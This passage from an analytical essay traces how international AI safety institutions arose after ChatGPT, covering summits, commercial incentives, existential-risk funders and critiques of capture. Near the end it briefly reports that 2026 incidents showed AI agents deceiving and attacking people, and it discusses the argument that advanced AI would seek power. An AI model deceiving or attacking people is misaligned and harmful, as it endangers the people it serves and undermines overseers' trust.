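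The concentrated chip supply can similarly serve both national competition and international cooperation. To protect its lead, the United States restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. No international agreement yet uses control of the chip supply to enforce a common limit.

The lack of an existing agency made it easier to create new ones. Governments that want to change the rules for pandemics have to work through WHO, which has its own treaties and old disputes, whereas in 2023 nobody was in charge of frontier AI. Yet the Global Priorities Project had expected novelty to be an obstacle, because few existing legal tools apply to a new technology and nobody knows what form new ones should take. Both views have some support, since governments could easily found a forum but had little agreed law to build on. The lack of an agency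 cannot have been the main reason institutions for AI appeared so quickly, because self-replicating nanotechnology had no agency either and still has none.

### Profit, prestige and cheap promises

Commercial benefits gave every government a reason to attend AI meetings, even if it wasn't concerned about extinction. The same was true on a smaller scale of nanotechnology, since its technical committees deal with materials that companies want to sell. Asteroids offer almost no profit, and only a small circle of specialists helped set up the two asteroid organizations.

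Restraining AI would mean giving up some of the same benefits. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and recent British policy shows how such potential attracts governments. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. In November 2024, according to the New Statesman (2026), he was the guest at a meeting where Keir Starmer's cabinet agreed on its commitment to AI. Clifford, who had prepared the summit, went on to write the government's plan for AI and growth. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (Meyer, 2025) reported that in February 2025 Britain signed up Anthropic to help transform public services in the same week that it renamed its safety institute. Anthropic is one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

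Host governments had their own ambitions. The House of Lords committee that dismissed talk of superintelligence in 2018 also proposed a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019. Sunak revived the idea as a summit on AI safety, and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. Before the summit, Clifford wrote that British leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment. O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI Safety Summit*, urged Britain to take on a problem-solving role in AI governance.

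Other governments did not want to leave that role to Britain. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that the United States was unwilling to cede leadership, and the country announced its own institute around the time of the summit. Soon afterwards, the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* suggested that British influence might already have peaked, as other countries took over the summit series. This rivalry helps explain why so many bodies, including one in Shanghai, now have overlapping tasks. But prestige cannot have been the original motive, because a government gains little by hosting a summit on a subject that few people have heard of.

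Signing a declaration also commits a government to little, whichever hazard in the table it addresses. That cannot explain why AI received more attention than mirror life, but it helps explain what governments were willing to sign. A month before Bletchley, campaigners set out in *Taking control* (2023) what they would count as success. They would consider the summit adequate if governments acknowledged that continued frontier development posed an extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit the scaling of AI, and insufficient if governments endorsed voluntary measures that did not address extinction. The Bletchley governments warned of catastrophe and loss of control but agreed on no limits, so they fell short of "adequate". The Institute for Government thought the same results were near the upper end of what had seemed politically plausible two weeks earlier.

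### From the 2002 paper to Downing Street

Before calling for an international framework, Bostrom recommended raising the profile of existential risks, complaining that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about these risks. People who shared his concern spent the next twenty years building institutes and raising money. In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the centre's founding among the milestones, along with Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute for research on beneficial AI.

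The community's most direct approach to diplomats came from the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of Bostrom's institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) In February 2016 it brought twenty academics and policymakers from five countries to Oxford. They came up with more than 140 possible objectives, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, and gave the highest rankings to these three:

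- side-events on existential risk at conferences such as Davos
- a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies
- international planning for engineered pandemics

Finland's foreign ministry paid for the 2017 report *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* and hosted a workshop in Helsinki. The report was launched at the Finnish Embassy in London, according to Oxford University's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017). The Global Priorities Project's three main recommendations were rules for research on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, exercises for engineered pandemics, and more international attention to existential risk. It discussed several ways to raise attention, including a General Assembly resolution and a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction, which might need a member state to champion it. It also warned that many reports are ignored.

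The report described superintelligence as a possible existential risk, but none of its three recommendations was specifically about AI. Six years before Bletchley, people close to Bostrom were recommending action on climate engineering and pandemics first. This makes it less likely that governments were simply carrying out the community's plan when they set up the AI institutions.

In 2026, Finland's president and prime minister helped lead the call to control frontier AI and explore a new international institution. The call closely resembled the 2017 ideas, but the resemblance is not evidence that one led to the other. The leaders did not mention the earlier report or use the term "existential risk". Finland has also had a parliamentary committee for the future for decades, so a national habit of thinking ahead could explain both its funding in 2017 and its leadership in 2026.

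The links in 2023 are better documented. In March the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers, in an open letter, to stop training the largest models for six months. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, signed the letter, and in June Sunak put him in charge of the taskforce that became Britain's safety institute. The Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that by then had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to Semafor. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the wider community grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton University's *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* adds that the community's members now work throughout industry, academia and policy organisations.

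These records show who had access and who paid whom, but not whether a British minister read the 2002 paper or whether Sunak would have ignored the subject without the community. The best evidence of influence is that, within months of ChatGPT's release, ministers used the community's vocabulary and hired people who shared its concerns. Some of the history also comes from insiders, since Ritchie and colleagues work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute.

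### The charge of capture

Critics object to this influence. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the focus on long-term risk would divert Congress from rules that would restrict technology firms sooner. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) alleged that Britain's taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest". In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute argues that existential concerns often overshadowed the material harms of corporate control over AI.

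The summit's defenders mostly answer by pointing to what it achieved. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* described bringing political and industry leaders together to manage AI's risks as unquestionably good. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* called the meeting a substantive contribution to global governance. These replies do not settle whether anybody had a conflict of interest. The record is mixed on whether extinction crowded out other subjects. President Biden's executive order, timed to coincide with the summit, dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as frontier models. The EU passed its AI Act the following March, but Congress passed no comparable law.

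Capture by funders and capture by companies would also have different results. Funders who feared extinction would want limits on the largest models, while companies would prefer voluntary measures that they help to write. Governments mostly chose voluntary measures. Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" but, as the AI Now Institute recounts, was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. That fits the suspicion that company heads found it easy to ask for rules when none were close to being adopted. The funders have had less success. Open Philanthropy supported many advisers in Washington, but the US government now rejects international control of AI.

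*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a different objection. It challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and concludes that policy interest has outrun the support for that argument. As a sign of this interest, it mentions a gift of over $600 million to the Future of Life Institute. The incidents later in 2026 showed that AI agents can deceive and attack people, which is far short of showing that they would try to overpower humanity. But governments do not need the power-seeking argument to justify testing for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and much of the institutes' work is testing of that kind.

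### Why speed did not bring strength

ChatGPT and the warnings from people who build AI best explain why the institutions appeared when they did. The existential-risk community had already prepared an explanation of the danger and trained people to work on it, so governments did not have to start from nothing. But it had persuaded few governments during two decades without such a shock, and its 2017 proposals on pandemics had no comparable success.

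AI's commercial value explains more of what happened next. It drew governments and companies into talks, made hosting attractive, and gave almost everyone a reason to avoid binding limits. The companies' control over access had a similar effect on testing. Governments could then respond to public concern with declarations that committed them to little, so new bodies could multiply even as the United States turned against international rules.

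Weak institutions do less harm in dealing with asteroids, where one rich country can do most of the work, than in dealing with AI, which requires what Barrett calls mutual restraint. Voluntary bodies are least useful where each participant gains by continuing while the others stop.
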